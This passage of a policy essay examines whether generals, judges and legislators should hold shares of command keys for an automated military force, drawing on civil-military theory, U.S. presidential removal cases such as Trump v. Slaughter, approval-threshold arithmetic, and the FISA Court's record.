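Betts and Waxman, who proposed that two cabinet members certify nuclear orders, warned against relying on military disobedience instead, because nobody can count on it in a crisis and because officers who got used to disobeying would weaken civilian control in ordinary times too. The same objections apply to Milley's reported instruction. Even people who are glad he gave it might not want every future chairman to decide which presidents deserve prompt obedience.

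In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the classic account of civilian control, the political scientist Samuel Huntington favoured what he called objective control, under which officers run their own profession with little interference and in return stay out of politics and carry out civilian decisions. Under subjective control, a party or class keeps the army obedient by making it share that group's interests. Giving a general a share of the command keys would move a country towards subjective control. Approving a war is a political act, so each party would want a general who agreed with it, and officers who hoped for the post would learn to show their politics.

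In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver, another political scientist, treats officers as agents whom civilians employ. Civilians cannot watch everything officers do, so officers can stall or work around a policy they dislike, and how often they do so depends partly on whether they expect punishment. Feaver insists that civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer may argue against a foolish war but must then fight it, because voters can remove a president but not a general. By this standard, Milley could properly insist on being heard but had to carry out orders even if he still disagreed with them.

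Supporters of a formal share can reply that it would not involve disobedience. If a statute makes an order valid only after three of five holders approve it, an officer who withholds approval has defied nobody, because no valid order exists yet. Congress would have given her that choice openly, and the machines would enforce the requirement whether or not a watch officer was willing to make a telephone call. This largely answers Betts and Waxman but not Feaver, since a law can give an unelected officer power over a decision to go to war without making her answerable to the voters. Congress would also have to amend the rule that bars the chairman from command.

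### What a military share would change

An officer who refuses an order today has to believe it is unlawful, and a court can later decide she was wrong. If she held a share of command authority, she could refuse to approve a lawful blockade because she thought it risky, expensive or bad for her service. The machines would check only whether she had approved, not her reasons. Congress could tell her to consider only legality, but could enforce that limit only afterwards, by questioning or punishing her.

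How much power a general has to block orders depends on the approval rule. If every order needs military approval, one general can prevent the elected government from defending the country. Under a 3-of-5 rule, she can block an order only if two other keyholders also refuse, which intrudes much less on civilian control.

Yet under the same rule her share can help a president who wants to misuse the force. Suppose the president and the defence secretary have approved an improper order and need one more approval. As before, each other holder independently approves such an order with probability 0.2. If the majority leader and the judge are the only others, the order passes 36% of the time. Adding the senior officer while keeping the threshold at three raises this to 49%, because the president has one more person to ask. If the officer approves whatever the president wants, it rises to 100%.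 Training officers to obey civilians therefore makes them poor holders under a plain threshold. Raising the threshold to four when the officer joins would remove this problem, because even with an obedient officer the order would pass 36% of the time, the same as without her.

A plain 3-of-5 rule also lets holders act without the president. Under such a rule, Schlesinger, Brown and the majority leader could have validly ordered the 82nd Airborne into Washington in July 1974 over Nixon's objection. That might save a republic from a president who refuses to leave office, but it would also let a defence secretary and a general, with one other holder's support, remove a president they disliked. A country that wants shares to serve only as a check should make the president's approval necessary but not sufficient for every offensive order.

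A milder option, closer to what Schlesinger asked of Brown in Hersh's account, is for the machines to send every major order to the defence secretary and the senior officer, then wait an hour before acting on it. Neither would have to approve the order, so neither could veto it by staying silent, and an enemy could not stop the force by cutting their communications. The two officeholders could use the hour to argue with the president or warn the other holders. If changing the software required approvals besides the president's, he could not waive the delay as he can waive today's directives. Orders to intercept incoming missiles would have to be exempt.

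## Holders the president can dismiss

A defence secretary who holds a share can refuse to approve an order, but the president can dismiss him and appoint someone who will approve it. The president can also remove the senior military officer from her post. If their successors receive working shares at once, the president in practice controls three of the five shares in the five-holder example, enough to meet a 3-of-5 rule without anyone else's agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has made it much harder for Congress to protect such officials from dismissal.

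### One evening in October 1973

On 20 October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who wanted White House tape recordings as evidence in the Watergate case. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Solicitor General Robert Bork, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, then received the order and dismissed Cox that night.

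A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox to be dismissed only for "extraordinary improprieties". Bork revoked the regulation three days after dismissing him. In November a federal judge ruled that the dismissal had been illegal, but by then another prosecutor had the job.

Bork believed that Nixon had the legal power to give the order. He later said that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had urged him to stay so that the department would still have a leader. A replacement keyholder could have equally respectable reasons for approving an order that two predecessors had refused.

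The refusals still caused a public outcry, and within days Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes Cox had wanted and the House of Representatives began to consider impeachment. But an automated force could occupy a capital in one night, before any such reaction could build.

A president who can keep replacing key holders will probably find one who complies. If each holder independently had a one-in-five chance of approving an improper order, at least one of three would approve it 49% of the time, and at least one of ten would approve it 89% of the time. The real chances are probably higher, because a president would choose replacements he expected to agree.

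### How far Congress could protect officials

The law on dismissing officials changed direction several times in the century before *Slaughter*. In *Myers* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the president to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it held that Congress could limit the reasons for dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court thought the president did not need full control of the commission because its work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

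After Cox's dismissal, Congress created independent counsels, prosecutors whom the attorney general could remove only for good cause. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Morrison* (1988), reasoning that it did not prevent the president from doing his constitutional job. But in *Seila Law* (2020), it refused to let Congress protect the single director of a consumer finance agency. That left two exceptions to the president's power of dismissal, one for expert commissions with several members and one for some inferior officers, who work under another official below the president.

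None of these decisions would have protected a defence secretary, since even *Humphrey's Executor* accepted that a president could dismiss "purely executive" officers at will. The case would have been useful mainly as a precedent for giving a share of the command keys to a new commission whose members served fixed terms.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed him to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these, and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this limit on dismissal was unconstitutional.

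Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. No president can carry out every law himself, so the officials who help him are using his power, and he can answer to voters for their actions only if he can dismiss those he does not trust. Roberts also read the 1789 laws that set up the first departments, including the War Department, as assuming that the president could already remove department heads. He concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the commission's members because it exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues on the government's behalf. Roberts overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

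Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that the convention that wrote it did not discuss the president's power to dismiss officials. In her view, the debate of 1789 settled that the Senate had no part in dismissals but left open whether Congress could limit the reasons for them. She cited scholars who agree with her on this point, though they broadly support the majority's view of the presidency. Congress had also protected commissioners since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this.

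The two sides largely agree on what the power of dismissal does, and on either view an official whom the president can dismiss is a weak check on him. Roberts wants dismissal to make officials answer to the president. Sotomayor quotes the warning in *Humphrey's Executor* that an official who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

Sotomayor's position might not protect a military keyholder from dismissal either. In a footnote, she says the courts could still block laws that prevent a president from carrying out his own duties in areas such as war and foreign affairs. Even judges who think *Slaughter* was wrong could therefore strike down a law that let a defence secretary keep his post against the president's wishes.

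Roberts did not rule on judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or say whether Congress may still protect inferior officers from dismissal. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had accepted that his argument's logic extended to them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's broad language could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

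### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and a president may remove them early only "for cause".

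The Court held that the government should have told Cook the charges and let her answer them, perhaps only in writing. It also held that judges could keep a governor in office while they considered whether her dismissal was lawful. In Roberts's view, the government's argument would have turned the protection into "at-will employment" (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). But the Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause, or fully define the term. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official quoted by Semafor, said it remained to be seen how a second attempt to remove a governor would fare.

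The Court based the exception on history. The First Congress had created a national bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and the Court treated the Federal Reserve as its descendant. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked why this reasoning should apply only to agencies concerned with money.

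The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may now look for similar founding-era precedents when they judge other protections against removal. A general who held a share of the command key would struggle to find one. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and *Slaughter* counts the War Department among those whose heads he could always dismiss. Roberts also recalls that George Washington, as wartime commander, complained about the delays of Congress's executive committees. Most early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and the framers rejected that model for the presidency. Requiring several approvals for every military order would be much like that model.

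The use of force at home has a better precedent. A law of 1792 let the president call out the militia against people who resisted federal law only after a federal judge had notified him that the courts and marshals could not cope. Washington obtained this notice from Justice James Wilson before he sent troops against the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania, in 1794. Congress dropped the requirement the next year. Because the law required an outsider's approval and did not protect any executive official from dismissal, it would be a much stronger precedent for a judge who held a share than for a general. Still, Washington and an early Congress accepted that the president needed an outsider's agreement before he used troops at home.

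### Losing a post and losing a commission

By law, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs serves a four-year term at the pleasure of the president, who can remove her from the post at any time without giving a reason. Removing her from the armed forces is harder. In peacetime, the president cannot dismiss a commissioned officer by order. Dismissal normally requires a court-martial, although boards can also discharge officers for misconduct or poor performance. In wartime, the president can dismiss an officer by order, but the officer may then demand a trial.

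In *Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court enforced the peacetime rule in favour of a naval cadet engineer, holding that Congress could restrict the dismissal of an inferior officer appointed by a department head. *Slaughter* did not overrule *Perkins*, but Sotomayor pointed out that the majority's logic offers little support for it. *Perkins* would not protect a chairman's post in any case, because the president appoints the chairman with the Senate's consent.

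The rules on commissions do little to protect a command key share, because the share goes with the post rather than with the commission. They do make it less risky for an officer to refuse, because she can expect to retire with a pension. Even the pension is not completely safe, as the attempt to reduce Senator Mark Kelly's retired rank and pension showed.

On 21 February 2025 Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, who had served less than a year and a half of his term as chairman. He thanked Brown but gave no reason. The same evening, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was also replacing the head of the navy, the air force's second-ranking officer, and the top uniformed lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The law forbids officials in his department to interfere with those lawyers' independent advice, but it did not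 prevent their dismissal.

The dismissals continued in April 2025, when General Timothy Haugh lost command of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse was dismissed as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in August, two months after the agency's early assessment of American strikes on Iran contradicted Trump's claims of success.

The dismissals show that a president can quickly remove the officer most likely to hold a military share, and replace the people who would tell that officer whether an order was lawful or whether the intelligence behind it was sound. Nobody has shown that any of the dismissed officers had refused an order, and a new president may reasonably want advisers he trusts.

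### Counting independent holders

A key holder's independence in practice depends partly on whether the president has time to replace them. A president cannot replace a defence secretary in the ten minutes before missiles arrive, but can easily do so while planning a deployment for the following week. For any order that can wait a day, a cautious designer should treat keys held by people the president can dismiss as if the president held them.

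The number of outside approvals a president needs is then the threshold minus the number of shares he controls. If he controls three shares, he needs no outside approval under a 3-of-5 rule, one under 4-of-5 and two under 5-of-5. The 3-of-5 rule also gives him an absolute veto, because the majority leader and the judge have only two shares between them.

The figures in the table apply if the president wants the order and independent holders approve 90% of proper orders and 20% of improper ones, as before.

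| Rule | Improper orders that pass if the other four are independent | Improper orders that pass if the president controls three shares | Proper orders that pass if the president controls three shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 18.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.7% | 36% | 99% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.16% | 4% | 81% |

When the president controls three of the five shares, a 4-of-5 rule lets through about twice as many of his improper orders as a 3-of-5 rule does when the other four holders are independent. The 4-of-5 rule is still far better than no check, and it blocks only one proper order in a hundred.

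Adding executive holders can make the system look safer without restraining the president. Suppose the attorney general and the secretary of state also received shares, and the threshold rose to 4-of-7. The president would control five shares and could act alone. The threshold must exceed the total number of shares held by the president and the officials he can dismiss to require any outside approval.

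This count is deliberately pessimistic, because some officials would refuse the order and lose their jobs, as Richardson did, and others would warn the remaining holders before they left. But a president may never have to dismiss anyone, because an official who expects to be dismissed for refusing may approve the order instead.

### Protecting the shares

The simplest remedy is to give shares to people outside the executive branch, since a president cannot dismiss a judge or a legislator. *Slaughter* raises doubt about even this remedy. In 1790 Congress created the Sinking Fund Commission to manage the national debt, and its five members included the chief justice and the vice president. Roberts says the president could have removed those two from the commission, though not from their main offices. Sotomayor replies that there is no evidence any president ever did so, and that a president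 could not have appointed another chief justice to fill the seat.

If Roberts is right, a president might be able to take away a judge's share while leaving her on the bench. His gain would depend on how the system treated the vacancy. If every order required four approvals, he would still need the majority leader's approval after removing the judge, and removing both the judge and the majority leader would leave nobody able to authorise an order. If the rule instead required approval from four-fifths of the remaining holders, removing both would give him control of the whole force. The Federal Trade Commission shows the danger of letting the remaining members carry on, since Trump's dismissals left two Republicans in charge of a body meant to have five members from more than one party.

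The threshold should therefore be a fixed number of approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress may still be able to require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act. A 4-of-5 rule is a supermajority requirement. But a court might not accept the comparison, because Congress gave the commissions their powers, whereas a president can argue that his command of the armed forces comes from the Constitution.

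A second remedy is for a share to lapse when its holder is dismissed, and for the successor's share to start working only after a delay. Suppose the senior officer refuses an order under a 3-of-5 rule. The president and the defence secretary then have two approvals and need a third from the majority leader or the judge. If the president dismisses the officer, he still needs approval from one of those two people until her successor's share starts working.

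The same rule would also let the president immediately dismiss a holder who had sold his share to a foreign power, without giving the president control of that share.

Senate confirmation would provide some delay. Brown's successor, Dan Caine, took office seven weeks after Brown's dismissal. But a friendly Senate could confirm someone in a day, so a fixed waiting period of perhaps sixty days would be safer. The delay should also apply after a resignation, because Richardson's resignation had the same effect as a dismissal. If a holder dies, a deputy named in advance should receive a working share immediately, so that an enemy cannot easily paralyse the force by killing holders.

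A delay causes problems even when nobody has died. If a president dismissed two incompetent officials during a war, only three shares would still work, and a 4-of-5 system could not issue any orders until a fourth started working. Exempting defence against attack would reduce this danger, but it would still be hard to decide what counts as defence.

The president can still dismiss anyone under a lapse or a delay, so both fit *Slaughter* better than a law limiting the reasons for dismissal would. But he could object that he needs working assistants of his own choice. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may saddle a president with people he cannot work with, and a president might argue that sixty days in which the defence secretary's share does not work is just as bad. No court has ruled on such an arrangement.

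The best argument against both remedies is that voters elect the president and can hold him responsible. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Charles Pinckney, another delegate to the 1787 convention, said a strong council would thwart a president and a weak one would let him hide behind it. If four holders approved a disastrous war, the president could blame the other three. If two holders blocked the defence of an ally, voters might never learn who they were.

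The machines could record every approval and refusal under the holder's name, which would make responsibility easier to trace once the government released the records. Voters still could not remove a judge whose refusal they disliked.

Voters can judge operations abroad at the next election, which is a good reason to leave the president in control of them. That argument is weak for sole control of troops at home, because he could use them to prevent the election. A state could accept a 3-of-5 rule for foreign operations, even though this leaves the president largely in charge, and require four approvals for any domestic deployment.

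## Judges as holders: the FISA Court as a model

A president cannot dismiss a judge, which makes judges natural candidates to hold a key share outside the executive branch. Some American judges already approve secret government actions in advance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. A judge with a command key share would have to work much as the FISA Court's judges do, in secret and usually after hearing only the government.

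### How the court decides

Congress created the court in 1978. Presidents had long ordered wiretaps for national security without warrants, and a Senate committee led by Frank Church had recently revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on political opponents and civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr. In 1972 the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, but it left open whether the government needed one for agents of foreign powers. Under the 1978 act, the government could keep such surveillance secret but normally needed approval from one of the court's judges.

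The chief justice alone chooses the court's eleven judges from the federal district judges, who have life tenure. Under the U.S. Code, they must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and each may serve only one term of up to seven years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* (2014) describes proposals to let other officials choose the judges, including a bill that would have given that power to members of Congress.

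The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* sets out what the judge must find. The attorney general must have approved the application. The facts must give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or about to use, the telephone line or other facility to be monitored. The agency also needs rules limiting what it keeps about Americans, and a senior official must certify that it is seeking foreign intelligence. If the target is an American, the judge can reject that certification only if it is clearly wrong. The judge mainly checks who the target is and leaves the government to decide whether the surveillance is worthwhile.

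Walton (2013), then the FISA Court's presiding judge, described the procedure in letters to Congress. One judge is on duty in Washington each week. The government normally submits a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff studies the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge then indicates whether she is inclined to approve the application, wants more facts or would impose conditions. The government can rewrite the application, ask for a hearing or drop it. At a hearing, the judge questions a Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency without the target present.

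Since 2015 the FISA Court has had to appoint an outside adviser when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate. The advisers need security clearance, and they address only the issues the court gives them. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the court and its appeal court made seven such appointments in 2024, when the government submitted 352 applications. Only the government, the judge and her staff therefore see most applications.

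A judge who refuses an application must write down her reasons. The government can then appeal to a three-judge court of review, but it cannot take the same application to another of the court's eleven judges. Command keys would need the same rule, because a president who could ask all eleven in turn would probably find one who approved. The weekly rota creates a similar weakness, because a president could delay an order until a sympathetic judge came on duty.

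In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance before a judge has ruled, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses or seven days pass without an order, the surveillance has to stop, and the government generally cannot use what it learned.

A similar rule would stop an enemy from paralysing an automated force by cutting off access to the judge. But a missile strike can't be undone, even partly, as a wiretap can by destroying the recording. Seven days would also be long enough for a coup. For a deployment at home, the machines would have to withdraw unless the judge approved it within a few hours.

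### Two readings of the approval rate

For decades the official reports recorded almost no refusals. The Department of Justice (1997) counted 839 applications in 1996, all of which the court granted without changes. In 2002 the court approved 1,226 of 1,228 applications and modified the other two, and the department appealed both changes (Department of Justice, 2003). The *2013 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Report* lists 1,588 applications that included electronic surveillance, none of which the court denied in whole or in part.

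Critics concluded that the court was a rubber stamp. Its judges reply that these reports count only final applications and so omit any draft the government dropped after learning that a judge would refuse it. The Administrative Office now publishes figures that include those drafts and the changes judges made to proposed orders. Its figures for surveillance and searches are in the last two rows of the table.

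| Year | What the report counts | Applications | Orders modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Final applications | 839 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2002 | Final applications | 1,228 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | Final applications and dropped drafts | 308 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | Final applications and dropped drafts | 257 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

The Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025. By the department's method, the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified eight. By the Administrative Office's method, judges modified or refused, at least in part, 100 of 257 applications, or 39%.

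Other evidence suggests that judges read the applications closely. Walton found that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters in the summer of 2013, a year in which the official report recorded no denials. Judge James Boasberg, who also served on the court, said judges ask how agents know that the target, and not his wife, will use a computer, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) announced that in January 2025 the court refused to allow a surveillance technique because the government's proposed use of it did not meet the act's requirements.

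But a modified order still lets some surveillance go ahead. The Administrative Office counts a shorter duration or an extra reporting duty as a substantive modification. Judges refused only about 1% of the 2025 applications outright. Walton also conceded that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a matter of judgement.

He pointed out that judges refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps even less often, turning down five of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012. By that comparison the FISA Court is not unusually lenient, though judges everywhere may tend to approve requests when they hear only one side. The percentages cannot show whether judges are too lenient, because nobody outside the system knows how many applications deserved refusal.

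A judge with a command key share would probably narrow more orders than she refused, for example by reducing the area or duration they covered. Because each share approves one exact order, the other holders would have to approve any version she changed, so she would need to see a draft before they signed. The FISA Court's seven-day draft period would suit a planned deployment but would be too slow for responding to an invasion.

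### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. It renewed the order three times in 2017. A different judge approved each of the four applications.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported seventeen significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page. The FBI had presented contacts with Russians as grounds for suspicion, but had not told the court that another government agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, or that he had informed that agency about some of his meetings with Russian intelligence officers. It had also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents were funding.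 In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that cast doubt on those reports, but the later applications did not disclose the contradictions. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency, and he later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications had lacked probable cause. In 2020 Horowitz checked a sample of other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 whose files he could examine, although the department judged that very few of these problems mattered.

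The judges could hardly have caught these omissions, because the FBI held the missing facts and no opposing party was there to supply them. Asking four judges did not help either, since each relied on what the same agency chose to disclose. Keyholders who all read one intelligence file would have the same problem.

The case should especially worry anyone who wants a judge to check a general's claim that rebels are about to seize the capital. She could tell whether the claim, if true, would justify a deployment, but not whether it was true. A judge who shared command authority would need her own access to the underlying intelligence, and perhaps a lawyer assigned to look for what the government had left out.

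### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Congress tried to fix some of this in April 2024. Applications must now rest on sworn statements, and the law limits the government's use of material from political organisations or news media, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 7888*. When the target is an American, a lawyer chosen by the presiding judge must give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and any weaknesses. If practicable, the judge who issued an order against an American must also hear any request to extend it. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face at least suspension without pay or removal.

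The reviewing lawyer makes it harder for a weak argument to pass, but she too starts from the government's file. Having the same judge follow a case should help if later evidence contradicts the first application, provided that somebody tells the judge.

The 2024 act also entitled certain congressional leaders to attend the court's proceedings, where they have no vote. The Record reported that the court had admitted several lawmakers, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee.

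The court's other main task is now in doubt. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, agencies could target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The judge approved the rules for choosing targets and handling information, for up to a year at a time. This power expired on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force remain valid until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In late November, Himes and other senior Democrats wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms. The lapse does not affect individual orders or the attorney general's emergency power (Homeland Security Newswire, *FISA Section 702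 Lapsed on Friday*, 2026).

A judge could approve an automated force's routine work the way the FISA Court approves surveillance under Section 702. The judge would set rules for border patrols, for example, once a year instead of reviewing each patrol. But approvals this long can outlast the law behind them, by nine months in the case of Section 702, so an order to an automated force should expire when the statute it depends on does.

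Just before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. A president who lost a judge's approval for a deployment might also try to replace it with an executive order. With command keys, the order would not be enough, because the machines would still require the judge's share.

### Proposals for a drone court

In September 2011 an American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. No American court had tried him. In February 2013, while the Senate was considering John Brennan's nomination to lead the CIA, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea of a court like the FISA Court for such killings. The government would present its evidence in secret, and a judge would decide whether it could put a named person on its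 target list. The law professors Amos Guiora and Jeffrey Brand later argued that a drone court was a necessary restraint on the president.

Congress did not create a court to approve strikes, and some of the strongest opposition came from people who knew the FISA Court. James Robertson, a former judge on that court, argued that courts exist to decide disputes between parties. The Constitution lets federal courts decide legal questions only in a "case or controversy". *To Decide or Not to Decide, That is the Question* (Morrison, 2021) discusses this rule in lawsuits where both sides agree. If only the government appears, a judge who approves a strike may be giving it legal advice instead of deciding a case.

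Warrants are an old exception to the rule that judges hear both sides. An appeals court relied on the comparison to warrants in 1987 when it upheld the FISA Court, which also hears only one side. The law professor Stephen Vladeck answered that the target of a warrant can usually challenge it in some later proceeding, which a person killed by the government cannot do.

Appointing a lawyer to argue against the strike would help with the legal questions. Morrison describes how the Supreme Court appoints a lawyer to argue a side that neither party will defend. But a lawyer who cannot speak to the target cannot learn where the target was on a given day, or whether the man on the recording is the target's cousin.

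Another objection is that judges lack military expertise. Jeh Johnson, a former chief lawyer at the Pentagon, said in 2013 that whether a threat is imminent and whether soldiers could capture the target instead can change quickly. The facts behind a judge's approval on Monday might no longer be true by Thursday. A court could reconsider the case every few hours, but then the judge would in effect be helping to run the operation.

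Johnson also expected a drone court to approve almost everything, because the government would bring it only strong cases. Officials could then say a judge had authorised each killing, even if she had seen only a few pages of evidence and heard no opposing argument. This could make the public less likely to question a strike and make it harder to hold the officials who ordered it responsible.

Neal Katyal, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, proposed a panel of the president's security advisers instead of judges, with government lawyers arguing for and against each killing. The panel would hear both sides and have more expertise than judges, but the president could dismiss everyone on it.

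Most of these objections are weaker for a judge who approves the use of troops at home, because she would be deciding whether a category of operation was lawful rather than whether to kill a particular person. There is also some precedent, since the law of 1792 required the president to have a judge's notice before calling out the militia. The lack of an opposing party would remain a problem, though a lawyer for the affected state or for the legislature could fill that role if there were time.

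### Review after the strike

Israel's Supreme Court took a different approach in December 2006, in a case that the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel had brought almost five years earlier. The judges refused to rule that targeted killings were always lawful or always unlawful. They held that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in fighting, but they set conditions for each strike. The army must have well-founded information about the target's identity and activities, and it may not kill someone it could reasonably arrest. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate to the military advantage. An independent inquiry must examine each strike afterwards, and the court could then review its conclusions.

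This gives commanders rules in advance without making a judge approve each attack. Investigators can also find out who died and what the army knew, which a judge cannot do beforehand. But such investigations can take years. In July 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza home of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and killed at least thirteen civilians, many of them children. An official commission reported in 2011 that the harm had been disproportionate. It blamed faulty intelligence and did not recommend prosecuting anyone.

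American courts have been unwilling to review such decisions before or after a strike. In 2010, al-Aulaqi's father asked a federal court in Washington to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, that December. He held that the father had no right to sue on his son's behalf, and that the case raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or that judges have no workable legal standard to answer. To rule on the request, Bates would have had to decide how dangerous al-Aulaqi was and whether there was any alternative to killing him.

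Bates was also the presiding judge of the FISA Court at the time. He found it troubling that the government needed a judge's approval to listen to an American abroad but argued that no judge could examine its decision to kill him. After the strike, the family sued officials for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer thought a court could consider their claim but dismissed it because no law gave them a right to damages. Congress could create such a right, as Vladeck had recommended.

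Review afterwards makes sense for a strike abroad, because the court will still be able to hold officials to account. It offers much less protection against a coup, because a president who has used an automated force to seize the capital may have closed the court or replaced its judges. This is the best reason to require a judge to approve domestic deployments in advance, even though she will have worse information than she would afterwards.

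### Questions a judge could answer in minutes

In June 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *El-Shifa*, a case about a 1998 missile strike on a Sudanese factory. It said that judges may not decide whether a military action was wise but can sometimes decide whether the government had legal authority for it. A judge who holds a share of the keys should base its use on questions of legal authority and, for urgent orders, on those that need few facts.

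A judge could tell at once whether an order covers American territory if the order sets geographical limits that the machines enforce. Deciding whether the deployment is lawful may take much longer, as it did when judges reviewed the National Guard deployments of 2025. In the meantime, she could approve the deployment for a day or two, after which the machines would withdraw unless she renewed the approval.

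A judge could also tell whether the president's term has ended, because the Constitution ends it at noon on 20 January. She could then refuse an order from someone whose term was over without having to settle who won the election. Settling that may take far longer if both candidates claim to have won. The Florida dispute of 2000 lasted five weeks.

A judge can quickly decide whether a statute authorises an operation only if Congress has written the statute clearly. Presidents have used the 2001 law authorising force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks to fight groups that did not exist in 2001, and lawyers still argue about how far it reaches. If a law named the country, the enemy and an end date, a judge could rule within minutes.

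A judge with only minutes to decide whether a particular man is a terrorist leader, or whether a crowd outside parliament is an armed rebellion, would have to rely heavily on the people asking for her approval. More time would help her answer those questions, but not decide whether a strike was wise, because that depends on how much risk the country should accept and what it hopes to gain.

This makes a judge a poor fit for a simple 3-of-5 rule, which treats her approval as interchangeable with the others. Suppose the president and the defence secretary want a foolish war that an old statute clearly permits. If the judge considers only legality, she has to approve it, and hers is the third approval, so no legislator or officer needs to agree. If they want something clearly illegal, she refuses, but they can still get the third approval from the majority leader or the senior officer. A better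 rule would require her approval for every domestic deployment, in addition to the other approvals, and give her no share in operations abroad.

A required judge must also be reachable. If the judge on duty is dead or cut off, her share should pass to the next judge on a list fixed in advance, but if she has refused, it should not pass to anyone. The machines would therefore need to receive signed refusals as well as signed approvals. A president who could jam her refusal could make her appear unreachable and then ask the next judge.

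## Legislators and opposition leaders as holders

Legislators can weigh whether an operation is wise as well as whether it is lawful, while a judge should decide only whether it is lawful. Voters can remove legislators, and the president cannot dismiss them. But in the five-holder example, the only legislative share belongs to the majority leader, who may be in the president's party and want him to succeed. An opposition leader would not have that reason to approve a bad order, but may have other reasons to refuse a good one.

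### The Gang of Eight

American law already lets eight members of Congress, known as the "Gang of Eight," hear some of the president's most closely guarded secrets. They are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the arrangement to a 1980 law.

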